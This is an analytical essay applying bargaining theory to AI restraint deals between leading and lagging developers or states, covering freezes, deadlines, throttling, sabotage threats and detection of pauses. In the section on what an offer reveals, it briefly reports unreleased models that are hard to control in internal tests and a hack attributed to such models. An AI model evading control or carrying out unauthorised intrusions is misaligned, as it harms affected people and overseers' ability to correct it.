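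Chadefaux gives several historical examples. In the 18th century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. After the Second World War, the European Coal and Steel Community put French and German production of coal and steel, both essential for war, under a common authority, so Germany's economy could grow without giving it an uncontrolled military advantage over France.

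The equivalent for AI would be a verified freeze on both sides that preserves the gap between them. In the example, the leader's fallback would stay at 42 and the laggard's at 18. The leader could then sign without worrying about next year's negotiations, because even if the laggard took the whole surplus, the leader would still get 42, the same as from racing now.

| Split of the surplus in a year | Lead keeps shrinking: leader / laggard | Lead frozen: leader / laggard |
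|---|---|---|
| Laggard takes it all | 30 / 60 | 42 / 48 |
| Equal split | 45 / 45 | 57 / 33 |
| Leader takes it all | 60 / 30 | 72 / 18 |

For any given split, a freeze gives the leader 12 points more and the laggard 12 points less. The leader cannot safely sign until the laggard stops catching up, but catching up would get the laggard better terms. A freeze keeps the laggard in second place, so the laggard may refuse it.

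On these numbers, the laggard would be wrong to refuse a freeze with an equal split if the only alternative were an immediate race, since it gets 33 from the freeze and 18 from the race. But it may think that it can hold out for a better deal, or that the leader is bluffing about racing. It also has to trust the leader, because a freeze protects only the leader against later demands from the other side. If the leader later insisted on the whole surplus, the laggard would be back at 18 and would have made no progress during the year. The leader could reassure the laggard by giving it part of its share at signing, preferably in a form that does not help it build AI.

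*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, also suggests that a superintelligent system could itself be unwilling to help its host country disempower other nations. A laggard would have less to fear from a leader whose systems had this limit, but it would need a way to check that the limit was real and that the leader could not remove it.

Chadefaux lists other reasons why a state may refuse to limit its own power. One is that the sources of that power may be valuable in themselves. China, for example, might be unwilling to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbors. Limits on AI could raise a similar problem if they also held back medicine or industry.

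A deal can also fail because the rising side is impatient. It has to make sacrifices now for later benefits, and it will refuse if it cares much less about the future than the declining side does. Chadefaux suspects that autocracies are more patient than democracies, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. A shrinking American lead over China would be the opposite case. But he warns that it is hard to observe how much a state discounts the future, so this is only weak grounds for optimism.

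Countries and companies outside the deal also make it harder to reach, because a state that limits its power to satisfy one rival becomes weaker against all the others. In AI, the second-placed company might accept staying behind the leader but not being overtaken by the third. Including the third company would help, but then all three would have to agree on their ranking.

Leaders who accept second place can face a backlash at home. In 1930, an assassin tried to kill Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval agreement that many right-wing politicians and the army considered treason. A government that wants a freeze may also be unable to bind its successors.

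Some sources of power, such as knowledge and experience, are impossible to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such strengths count mainly in combination with material ones. AI research fits this argument fairly well. Researchers need chips to test ideas and train models, so limits on chips would restrain them even if their knowledge kept growing during the freeze.

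A freeze can also be expensive to maintain. Powell describes a separate reason for war, that deterring a rival forever may cost more than fighting it once. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. During an AI freeze, the leader would have to pay for inspections and stay ready to resume the race. In the example, the leader gains 15 points from a frozen deal with an equal split, so it would rather race if these costs exceeded 15 points.

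A deal could let the laggard close part of the gap, rather than freezing the gap completely or setting no limit on catching up. If the leader expects an equal split of the later surplus, it can accept a loss of up to 15 points in its fallback. If it expects only a quarter of the surplus, it can accept a loss of up to 7.5 points, which would allow its share of a race to fall from 70% to 57.5%. How much of the gap the laggard could close would depend on how far the leader trusts it not to press its advantage later, and on what the laggard can pay at signing.

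## Why laggards wait and what makes waiting costly

A laggard that is catching up can improve its terms by waiting. In the running example, it gets 33 of the 90 points from a deal today and 45 from a deal in a year, when it will have caught up with the leader. But the two sides keep racing during that year, and a catastrophe would leave nothing to divide. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p*, waiting is worth 45(1 − *p*) points to the laggard, which is more than 33 unless *p* is above about 27%.

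In the example, the whole race carries a 40% risk, so the laggard would take 33 today only if about two thirds of that risk fell within the first year. Gan instead assumes that three quarters of the risk falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month sprint. That leaves about 10 percentage points of risk for the first 15 months, and a laggard that believed this would wait until it had caught up with the leader.

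The laggard can also decide month by month. If its terms improve steadily, it gains one point a month, so waiting another month is worthwhile as long as that month's risk is below about 3%. The decision depends on the laggard's own estimate of the risk, so a government that puts it at 5% for the year has good reason to stall, even if the leader's scientists put it at 30%.

### Why the deal need not be late

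Suppose both sides put the year's risk at 10%. A deal made in a year is then worth 40.5 to each side now, or 81 in total, while a deal made now is worth 90 in total. The leader can offer the laggard 40.5 now and keep 49.5. The laggard loses nothing by accepting, and the leader does better than it would by waiting (40.5) or racing to the end (42).

| Risk during the year | Value today of a deal in a year, to each side | Most the leader can keep by signing now | Points lost by waiting |
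|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 5% | 42.75 | 47.25 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 40.5 | 49.5 | 9 |
| 20% | 36 | 54 | 18 |
| About 27% | 33 | 57 | 24 |

As long as waiting carries some risk, there is a deal today that both sides prefer to a deal in a year. With full information, a shrinking lead therefore changes the terms of a deal but not its timing. This holds only if the leader can hand over the extra 7.5 points today and both sides trust the terms to last.

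However, the terms change immediately. The leader's 57 points assumed that the two sides would race to the end if they didn't sign a deal today. If they would sign one in a year instead, the leader can keep at most 49.5 today, and splitting the 9 points saved by not waiting equally gives each side 45. If everyone expects the laggard to catch up, the leader can lose its bargaining advantage while it is still well ahead in AI. It gets 57 only if the laggard believes that refusing today's offer rules out a later one.

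### Alternating offers

The equal split is based on the alternating-offers model in Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players divide a pie of size 1, making one offer per period for as long as they like. The solution excludes threats that a player would not carry out.

Let δ be the value today of one unit received next period, the same for both players. A player making an offer has to leave the other exactly what that player could get by refusing. Refusing means making the next offer, one period later. If the player making an offer keeps *x*, then

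1 − *x* = δ*x*, so *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

With one offer a year and a 10% yearly risk, δ is 0.9 and the player who makes the first offer keeps 52.6%. If the players exchange offers every week, the advantage of going first almost disappears and each gets about half. The other player accepts the first offer because refusing would bring nothing better.

A risk of catastrophe works like impatience because it lowers the value of anything a side might get later. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons for settling, impatience and the risk that talks break down. In both cases, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution when the pressure to settle is slight. If equally patient sides are dividing a fixed number of points, this solution splits the surplus equally.

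If the leader and the laggard agree about the danger, the danger makes them equally impatient. If they openly disagree, the more worried side gets less of the surplus, so a leader that wants a deal because it is frightened may have to concede more. For example, a leader that sees a 10% risk in the coming year is about twice as impatient as a laggard that sees 5%, and if they are otherwise alike, the leader would get only about a third of the surplus.

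The model also works when the pie shrinks unevenly. In the version in Binmore and colleagues' 1989 survey, every deal available later must be worse for both sides than some deal available earlier. A dangerous race usually meets this condition, but a deal can gain value over time if the tools for checking compliance improve. If better inspections would let a deal signed a year from now cut the remaining risk to 5% instead of 10%, that deal would be worth 95 points instead of 90. Both sides could then gain from waiting as long as the risk during that year was below about 5%.

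Two sides may not agree at once even if both know everything relevant. Rubinstein also studied players who lose a fixed amount each round, whatever their share. If the amounts differ even slightly, the player who loses less takes the whole pie when going first. If the amounts are equal and not too large, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the players refuse offers, which delays agreement.

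Binmore and colleagues describe two further cases with many equilibria. When three patient players all have to consent, any division can be an equilibrium. The same is true of two very patient players if they can only divide the pie in whole units, such as cents. A restraint deal may have both features. Several laggards might have to sign, and some terms are all or nothing, such as whether a country admits inspectors to a data center. Each side may then hold out because it expects the others to give way.

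### What the lead is worth in the talks

If the leader can collect its 42 points only by walking out of the talks, they don't increase its share of a deal, because an even split of the 90 points already gives it 45. Economists call this the outside option principle. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether the race continues during the talks.

Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, uses two legal disputes to show when the principle applies. In a stylized version of one, a mining company had promised to restore a farm's topsoil, which would cost the company $30,000 but was worth only $8,000 to the farmer. If they split the surplus evenly, the farmer would get $19,000 for releasing the company from its promise. Wickelgren thinks the farmer would get just $8,000, because the company spends nothing while the talks continue, and once it has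 restored the soil, the farmer no longer has a claim to sell.

In the other dispute, a coal seller wanted a court to make its customer keep buying under a long contract. With such an order, the seller would have earned its profit every month while negotiating, so it could have demanded part of what the customer would save by ending the contract. Wickelgren's test is whether carrying out a threat reduces what remains to be done. A month's coal delivery leaves the two companies in the same position, with the next month's delivery still due, while each load of topsoil leaves less to restore.

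An AI race resembles both disputes. Developers earn money and improve their models each month, as the coal seller would have earned its profit. But each month also leaves less of the race to bargain over, and if one side gains a decisive lead, there may be nothing left to negotiate. Binmore and colleagues offer a more useful rule for this mixed case, which sets each side's fallback at what it would get if the two sides neither agreed nor walked out. The farmer would get nothing from such a stalemate, but AI developers would keep training and get the outcome of the race. That favors counting the 42 and the 18 in full.

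A truce during the talks would change this, but a fragile truce would change it less than a solid one. Suppose the two sides stop racing while they negotiate, and the talks may collapse into a race at any moment. Let λ be the yearly rate at which talks collapse and ρ the yearly rate at which both sides discount the future. Each fallback then counts only in the proportion λ/(λ + ρ), and the leader gets

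45 + 12λ/(λ + ρ).

The leader gets 51 if the two rates are equal and 54 if collapse is three times as likely. Agreeing to a truce before settling the terms is therefore itself a concession, worth up to 12 points in the example.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *An Outside Option Experiment*, by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, supported the outside option principle. Its subjects were London School of Economics students who had never studied bargaining theory.

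Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the players' patience, their outside options, the chance that the game would end and who moved first. The results largely refuted the theoretical predictions, and the players often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behavior changed as the predictions changed. The theory may therefore be a better guide to which way a lead shifts the terms than to how much it shifts them.

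The outside option may also be another deal whose terms are still open, as when an AI leader threatens to sign with a different laggard. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can choose between two buyers. If one values the good at 10 and the other at 8, the principle predicts a price of 8 when everyone is patient. Abreu and Manea find equilibria with any price from 5 to 10, some with costly delay. The price can be low if everyone expects the seller to return to a buyer who has just refused, because the buyers then hardly compete. If the better buyer instead fears that the seller will spend a long time in talks with the other before returning, the price can be high.

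The outcome also depends on when a side can leave. In face-to-face talks, a side usually has to hear one more offer before it leaves, which gives the other side a last chance to persuade it to stay. Binmore and colleagues report that if a player can leave immediately after the other refuses an offer, saying "this is my final offer" works in some equilibria and fails in others. A leader that relies on an ultimatum is betting that the laggard expects one of the equilibria in which it works.

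### Deadlines

Negotiators often settle at the last minute. Williams (1983) found that in one sample of lawsuits, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day itself. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) observed the same pattern in laboratory bargaining with a time limit. Changing the conditions of the game affected the terms of the agreements more than their timing.

One explanation is that whoever makes the last possible offer can demand nearly everything, because the other side must choose between a little and nothing. If neither side loses anything by waiting, each wants to make that offer. Secret deadlines can make the waiting worse. In one theoretical model, each side knows only its own deadline, and both wait until the earlier one arrives. The side with that deadline then concedes everything, however patient it is.

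Governments can create a deadline by scheduling a summit. Fears of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September 2026 meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set up an AI safety channel. This is far less than a restraint deal. A summit is a weak deadline because presidents can meet again. It puts pressure on them to announce something, but a channel for further talks is enough.

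The race itself may provide a firmer deadline. If danger follows Gan's pattern and the total risk is 40%, each of the last three months of the sprint adds about 10 percentage points of risk, so stalling becomes much more dangerous once those months begin. But the two sides would need to sign before then, because inspectors need time to count chips and set up monitoring. If they waited for the usual last-minute agreement, they could sign too late to carry it out.

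Nobody knows when such a period would start, and that may help because the uncertainty works like a constant risk of breakdown, which gives both sides a reason to sign now rather than wait for a known date. A leader could also set its own date, for example by announcing that it will begin a large training run on March 1 unless there is a deal. The laggard would have to believe that the leader would neither postpone the run nor keep negotiating after it started.

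### Threatening to throttle

The leader's government can try to make waiting worse for the laggard. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

Restricting China's supply of chips would make it catch up more slowly. Suppose its share of the race would then reach 40% in a year instead of 50%. A deal at that point would give it 39 points rather than 45. At a 10% yearly risk, those 39 points are worth 35.1 today, so the leader could keep almost 55 by signing now. Broader trade restrictions could hurt China while it waited without affecting its position in AI. If China lost 5 points this way over the year, waiting would be worth 35.5 to it instead of 40.5.

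Trade restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them. If the leader lost 5 points too, and the two sides split equally what they saved by signing now, each would still get 45. Both would be more eager to sign, but the leader wouldn't get better terms. For that, it needs a restriction that hurts the laggard more than it hurts the leader.

China has already retaliated against such restrictions. In trade talks in May and June 2025, it linked its controls on rare earth exports to American restrictions, including those on Nvidia's H20 chip, according to the consultancy RANE (2025). By the end of that year, fear of trade disruption was reshaping US strategy on chip exports and giving Beijing leverage, according to The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025). That leverage makes a US threat to throttle less believable. If China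 sees only an even chance that the United States will follow through, a threat that would be worth 5 points if it were certain is worth 2.5.

American policy has not been moving clearly toward throttling either. Fortune reported that at the September summit, the two governments promised to keep working on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods. In December, Rhodium Group judged in *Recursive Self-Denial* that a middle path was more likely than either a transactional approach to China or strict enforcement of controls on chips and compute. The United States could offer to lift existing controls in return for restraint, but the extra chips would help China catch up and press for more later. Threats may also reduce the trust both sides would need for inspections.

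### Sabotage by the laggard

Laggards can make threats too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state can sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

A believable threat of sabotage lowers what the leader can expect from a race. Suppose it cuts the leader's fallback today from 42 to 30 and leaves the laggard's at 18. An equal split of the surplus then gives the leader 51 and the laggard 39. The laggard gets 6 points more than before, even though its own fallback hasn't improved.

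The threat could also lead to an earlier deal. If the two sides would still be evenly matched in a year and get 45 each, the laggard would gain only 6 points by waiting rather than accepting 39 today, compared with 12 points under the original offer of 33. It would accept 39 if it put the year's risk above about 13%, but would accept 33 only if it put that risk above about 27%. The threat may also weaken while the laggard waits, because the leader can protect its data centers, spread its computing over more sites and store copies of its models elsewhere.

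Retaliation is the main reason to doubt the threat. If the leader's response would set the laggard back 12 points, the laggard's fallback falls from 18 to 6 and the terms return to 57 and 33. A strike on a data center could also start a war that harms both sides far more than this. Covert attacks are less likely to start one, but they may only slow the leader temporarily. The laggard also has to notice a dangerous project in time, and the leader has strong reasons to hide one.

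A laggard may also be more willing to wait if it is confident that it could sabotage the leader at the last moment, because it has less to fear from a race in the meantime. This confidence would be dangerous if it were mistaken, or if both sides had it about each other.

### When the lead is growing

A laggard that is falling further behind has more reason to hurry than the leader. Suppose the leader's share of a race will rise from 70% to 85% over the year. The fallbacks will then be 51 for the leader and 9 for the laggard, and an equal split of the surplus will give them 66 and 24. The laggard would rather have 33 today, whatever the risk. The leader has a reason to stall unless it thinks the year's risk is above about 14%.

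A better offer can again prevent the delay. At a 10% risk, waiting is worth 59.4 to the leader and 21.6 to the laggard, so the laggard could offer the leader 59.4 today and keep 30.6. The laggard would have to accept slightly worse terms than today's equal split to avoid much worse ones later, and it would need some assurance that the leader would keep the deal after becoming stronger.

A laggard has reason to accept a deal now only if it believes the lead will grow. The measured lags of the past year give it little reason to believe that, and Anthropic's forecast of a lead of 12 to 24 months depends on new American controls that a laggard may expect to fail. The two sides could easily hold opposite views about where the lead is going. If the leader expects 66 points from a deal in a year and the laggard expects 45, they expect 111 points between them from a deal worth 90. No deal today satisfies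 both unless they put the risk over that year above about 19%. Otherwise both prefer to wait, and evidence about where the lead is going would make a deal more likely than a better offer would.

### Pausing from behind

Some people concerned about AI risk argue that a laggard with no hope of winning should stop first, without waiting for a deal, because it may as well make the race safer. Once the laggard has visibly paused, they argue, the leader can slow down too without being overtaken, and has a reason to if it wants to avoid causing a catastrophe.

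This is demanding in the running example. Suppose the laggard's pause would lead the leader to slow down enough to cut the risk from 40% to 10%. The laggard gains only if it keeps more than two thirds of the share it would have had in a race, because 0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6. If that share was 30%, it must keep more than 20%. A laggard with a 3% share would have very little to lose, since the race would be worth 1.8 points to it.

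In either case, the laggard would have stopped competing, so what it kept would depend largely on how the leader chose to treat it. A laggard has no reason to pause if it regards the leader's victory as no better than a catastrophe, or if it expects to benefit from having the second-best AI, for example because it could still use that AI to defend itself.

The leader also has to pause when the laggard stops. For that, it needs to be able to check that the laggard has really stopped and to resume in time if the laggard starts again. It might instead use the laggard's pause to extend its lead, particularly if it thinks the danger is small. Either government could try to make the laggard's position hopeless. The leader's government could do this by racing harder or by cutting off chips, but racing harder adds to the danger that the pause was meant to reduce.

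A country three months behind, with a record of catching up, is also unlikely to conclude that it is certain to lose. The argument applies better to a company with little compute than to China, but a pause by such a company would take little pressure off the leader as long as stronger rivals kept developing AI.

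## What an offer reveals and who stops first

In a real negotiation, the leader knows much more about its own position than the laggard does. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. A laggard can compare itself with the public models, but it has to guess how far ahead the leader is and how dangerous the newest models are.

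Some evidence does get out. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A laggard can learn from such events that stronger models exist, but not how long the leader has had them or how soon the next ones will come.

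### Two readings of an offer

A laggard that receives an offer of restraint will wonder why the leader made it. If the leader expects to lose its lead, the laggard can get better terms by waiting. But if the leader has seen something dangerous, the laggard should make a deal quickly, because waiting is riskier and a deal is worth more than the laggard thought.

An offer alone shows the laggard that the leader is probably worried, but not whether it fears losing its lead or has seen danger. Suppose the laggard initially sees a 50% chance that the leader is confident, a 25% chance that it fears losing its lead, and a 25% chance that it has seen danger. A confident leader would make an offer 10% of the time, and a leader with either worry would make one 80% of the time. After an offer, the chance that the leader is confident drops to 11%, and the chance of each worry rises to 44%.

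The terms of the offer can reveal more. Suppose the leader in the running example expects its share of a race to fall to 50%. It might privately put the risk of a race at 40%, or at 10%, the same as under a deal.

| Leader's expected points | Race | Deal that freezes its share at 70% | Deal with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks a race carries a 40% risk | 30 | 63 | 45 |
| Thinks a race carries a 10% risk | 45 | 63 | 45 |

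A frightened leader and an unworried leader would both like a freeze, so an offer to freeze is no evidence of danger. A deal for equal shares would gain the frightened leader 15 points and the unworried leader nothing, so the unworried leader would not offer it if it also carried some burden, such as inspections.

However, if the frightened leader offers equal shares, it gives up the 18 extra points it would get from a freeze and reveals that it might settle for as little as 30. A laggard that still sees little danger expects 45 from a race, so it will insist on at least that much and may ask for up to 60. If the laggard comes to share the leader's fear, its fallback also drops to 30. The leader therefore gains more from evidence of danger that the laggard can examine than from proof of its own fear.

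### Proving a lead

A leader with a secure lead would like the laggard to know it, but saying so isn't convincing, because a leader that is losing its lead would say the same. Giving the laggard access to its best model would be more convincing, but would also help the laggard copy it. A mathematical proof produced by the model avoids part of this problem, because anyone can check it without seeing the model. But a proof doesn't show that the laggard lacks a comparable model, or that the lead will last.

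In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev said Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The United States built missiles faster instead, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), which describes this case, suggests that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race, although it would have revealed a weakness rather than a lead.

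The Soviet Union proved its lead in satellites by launching Sputnik in October 1957. The lead was narrow, and proof of it encouraged the United States to race. President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, then gave the American program more urgency, and the first American satellite followed four months after Sputnik.

The same contrast appears in their mathematical model. Two states each have a research capability and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance *k* is its capability minus its safety level. The first state wins with probability

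1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and 73% if *m* is 10. The winner then uses the technology, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both states, and losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 − *η*, where *η* measures the enmity between the two states.

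If the states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, where enmity is high, private knowledge becomes safer at *m* = 6.

The gap matters most when even a tiny performance lead guarantees victory. The leader's safety level is then the gap divided by *η*, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard's is (1 − *η*) times the leader's. If *η* is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard chooses 0.05. With the same *η*, the leader takes no risk if the gap is at least 0.9.

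These results suggest that a leader should prove a large lead but be cautious about proving a small one. If laggards expect this, they might treat silence as a sign that the lead is small. But an AI leader may also stay silent to avoid being copied, so its silence is harder to interpret.

An AI leader that wants to disclose its lead may do better to disclose it early, because races tend to become more decisive as the goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the United States could forecast the remaining work accurately, and it was putting less emphasis on safety.

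The states in this model cannot sign agreements or choose what to reveal, so the model is more useful for understanding the danger of a race than the terms of a deal.

### Delay as a signal

With full information, two impatient sides usually settle at once. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry (1987) study bargainers who have private information and can choose how long to wait between offers. Some delay to show that they are in a strong position, and this delay persists even when they can make offers more quickly. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, Cramton (1992) finds similar behavior when both sides have private information. A side that expects to gain a lot from a deal is more impatient and concedes earlier.

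Suppose the laggard doesn't know whether the leader is secure, with a fallback of 42 points from racing, or insecure, with a fallback of 30. The leader wants 57 points, which is what an equal split of the gain would give it if its fallback were 42. That is 15 points better than racing for a secure leader and 27 points better for an insecure one, so the insecure leader loses more if waiting uses up part of the gain.

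If the insecure leader admits its position, it can sign at once for 45 points, a gain of 15. It would rather pretend to be secure unless the wait destroys at least 12/27, or 44%, of what a deal would add. A secure leader that waits this long ends up with about 50 points, still more than the 45 it could accept immediately. But the delay destroys 13 of the deal's 30 points of surplus. If this loss comes entirely from added danger, the total risk of catastrophe rises from 10% to 23%.

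A leader also cannot use timing alone to show both that its lead is secure and that it is worried about danger. Alarming test results give a leader with a secure lead a reason to move quickly, but the laggard may think it is hurrying because its lead is shrinking. If the leader waits to show that its lead is secure, it looks less worried about the danger than it is.

A bargainer can sometimes signal strength by making a partial offer instead of delaying. In *Signaling bargaining power* (Bac, 2000), a buyer can do this by offering to buy only part of a good. If the buyer uses up the good, the buyer may lose nothing by signaling this way, but if the good is durable, a strong buyer may have to delay instead. An AI leader could likewise offer a six-month limit on large training runs before discussing permanent limits.

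Wickelgren (2009), in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, finds that a seller can do worse if it is able to sell elsewhere. This option can prevent a buyer who values the good little from proving it by waiting, which makes buyers who value the good highly less willing to accept the seller's offer immediately. An AI leader that could quickly turn to a different laggard might have the same problem.

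Negotiators may also wait to find out whether the other side would compromise. *Brook no compromise* (Yao, 2024) models two groups that prefer different reforms and can each rule out the other's preferred reform. This tactic fails if the other group prefers no reform. In 2017, Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives withdrew a health care bill after misjudging whether the most conservative members of their party would accept it.

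In Yao's model, groups willing to compromise hold back to learn. When leaks are more likely, they hold back longer, but fewer negotiations fail. Leaks about what a leader or laggard would accept could similarly prevent a badly judged ultimatum. However, Yao assumes that the groups lose nothing directly by waiting, whereas in an AI race the danger may grow while the two sides learn about each other.

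### When each side can see the other stop

Even if both sides want to stop, neither may want to stop first. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this problem with two equal firms. They start level and advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster can end both firms' profits forever. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

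When deciding whether to continue, a firm compares the growth in its profits with the hazard. Let *b*(*x*, *y*) be the proportional rate at which a firm's profits grow as it advances, when its own technology is at *x* and its rival's is at *y*. Let λ(*x*) be the hazard at *x*. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier (the most advanced technology that either firm reaches) ends up between two points:

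- The lower bound is the first *x* at which *b*(*x*, 0) ≤ λ(*x*). A firm whose rival had made no progress would stop here.
- The upper bound is the first *x* at which *b*(*x*, *x*) ≤ λ(*x*). A firm level with its rival would stop here if it expected the rival to stand still.

The lower bound holds because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional gain from advancing. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a firm without a serious competitor.

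The upper bound holds because either firm can end the race there. If one stops, the other sees it and no longer has a reason to advance. Both firms know this, so neither goes past the bound. They either stop together at the upper bound or stop at different points below it.

In one of their examples, the firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, the prize grows at a rate of 0.3, and competition for shares is moderate. The bounds are then about 1.9 and 3.5 units of development time. If the firms' shares did not depend on their technology, both would stop at 1.0. Competition therefore makes development go at least about 1.9 times as far, even with perfect information about who has stopped.

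### When detection takes time

If the rival takes time to notice a stop, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues, so each firm would prefer to stop second. The frontier can pass the upper bound while they wait, but if detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average detection lag. If detection is too slow, both firms may race forever, which would make disaster certain.

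In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, firms discount the future at 10% a year, so stopping together is worth ten times current annual profits. Racing forever is worth 1.18 times current annual profits, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74 times. The firms can get stuck racing forever only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. This threshold is so high because the assumed hazard, 1 per year, implies a 63% chance of disaster within a year. If the hazard were 0.6, the threshold would be seven years.

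Those limits assume that each firm knows the other is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm fears its rival may be a type that never stops. In the table, which uses their example and formulas, trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

| Average time to notice a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
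|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% |

With a two-year lag, the outcome depends on trust as follows:

- **Low trust, below 8.7%:** Both firms always race forever.
- **Intermediate trust, from 8.7% to 17%:** The firms may stop together immediately, but they may also race forever, because neither is willing to stop first.
- **High trust, above 17%:** Stopping first is better than racing forever, so two willing firms cannot be certain to race on. They may still do so by each waiting for the other, but at 30% trust the chance of this is at most 24%.

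With faster detection, a firm loses less by stopping first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also loses less by continuing until the rival has visibly stopped. This undermines a plan to stop together, because neither firm stops if both wait for confirmation.

Suppose trust is 8.3%. If detection takes three years, the two firms can stop together. If it takes one year, they always race forever, and if it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Cutting the detection lag from three years to one would therefore make them worse off, unless it kept falling to about six months.

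The required trust is low in this example because the danger is high. With a hazard of 0.6 and a two-year lag, a firm would need 38% trust, rather than 17%, to stop first. A laggard that doubts the danger therefore needs more reassurance about the leader.

### What changes when one side is ahead

*Racing to Ruin* models a race between two firms in which neither leads and neither can pay the other to stop. Unequal rivals should still be tempted to stop second, but the temptation would have different effects. In the model, the danger comes from pushing technology to new levels. If a leader stopped, the laggard could catch up without adding to this danger until it passed the leader. If catching up takes 12 months, as estimated earlier, the laggard would have about a year to notice the stop and decide whether to match it.

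A slow response would therefore do less harm than between equal firms, though the laggard would have a stronger reason to delay because it would be closing the gap. If the laggard stopped first, the danger at the frontier would not fall unless the leader followed. These are arguments for the leader going first, perhaps with a payment from the laggard for the lost ground.

This conclusion depends on where the danger comes from. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a leader and a laggard that may deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. In that case, a leader that stopped could create danger by letting the laggard catch up.

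In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh allow for unequal firms and for pauses that either firm can reverse. The most advanced technology is dangerous whenever it is ahead of what safety research can handle, even during a pause. In their cooperative strategy, the follower races until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, then waits for safety research or the follower to catch up.

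Whether the leader is willing to slow down depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one example, safety research has just caught up with the leader, and the follower is slightly behind. If the follower will also slow down once it catches up, the leader's restraint leads to lasting safety. If the follower will keep racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down until the follower catches up and 0.3448 if it races throughout. The difference is only 1.5%, so a small payment could change the leader's choice if the model allowed payments.

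The leader may also decide that it is too late to slow down. If safety research is far behind, waiting for it would give up growth and still leave the leader exposed to disaster, so the leader keeps racing even under the cooperative strategy. A leader's refusal to pause is therefore not good evidence that it considers its models safe.

### Offers a laggard can believe

A laggard has more reason to believe an offer if it can check the leader's claims. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal progress on unreleased models, for example through outside evaluators such as METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. In their model, a firm that secretly races for a year while its rival does safety research gains a six-month lead if firms advance half as fast when doing safety research as when racing.

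In this model, lasting restraint is impossible when the danger is low, regardless of openness. When the danger is high enough, restraint is possible even with long delays in detection. Openness makes the most difference at intermediate levels of danger, where restraint is possible only if the rival learns about new capabilities soon enough.

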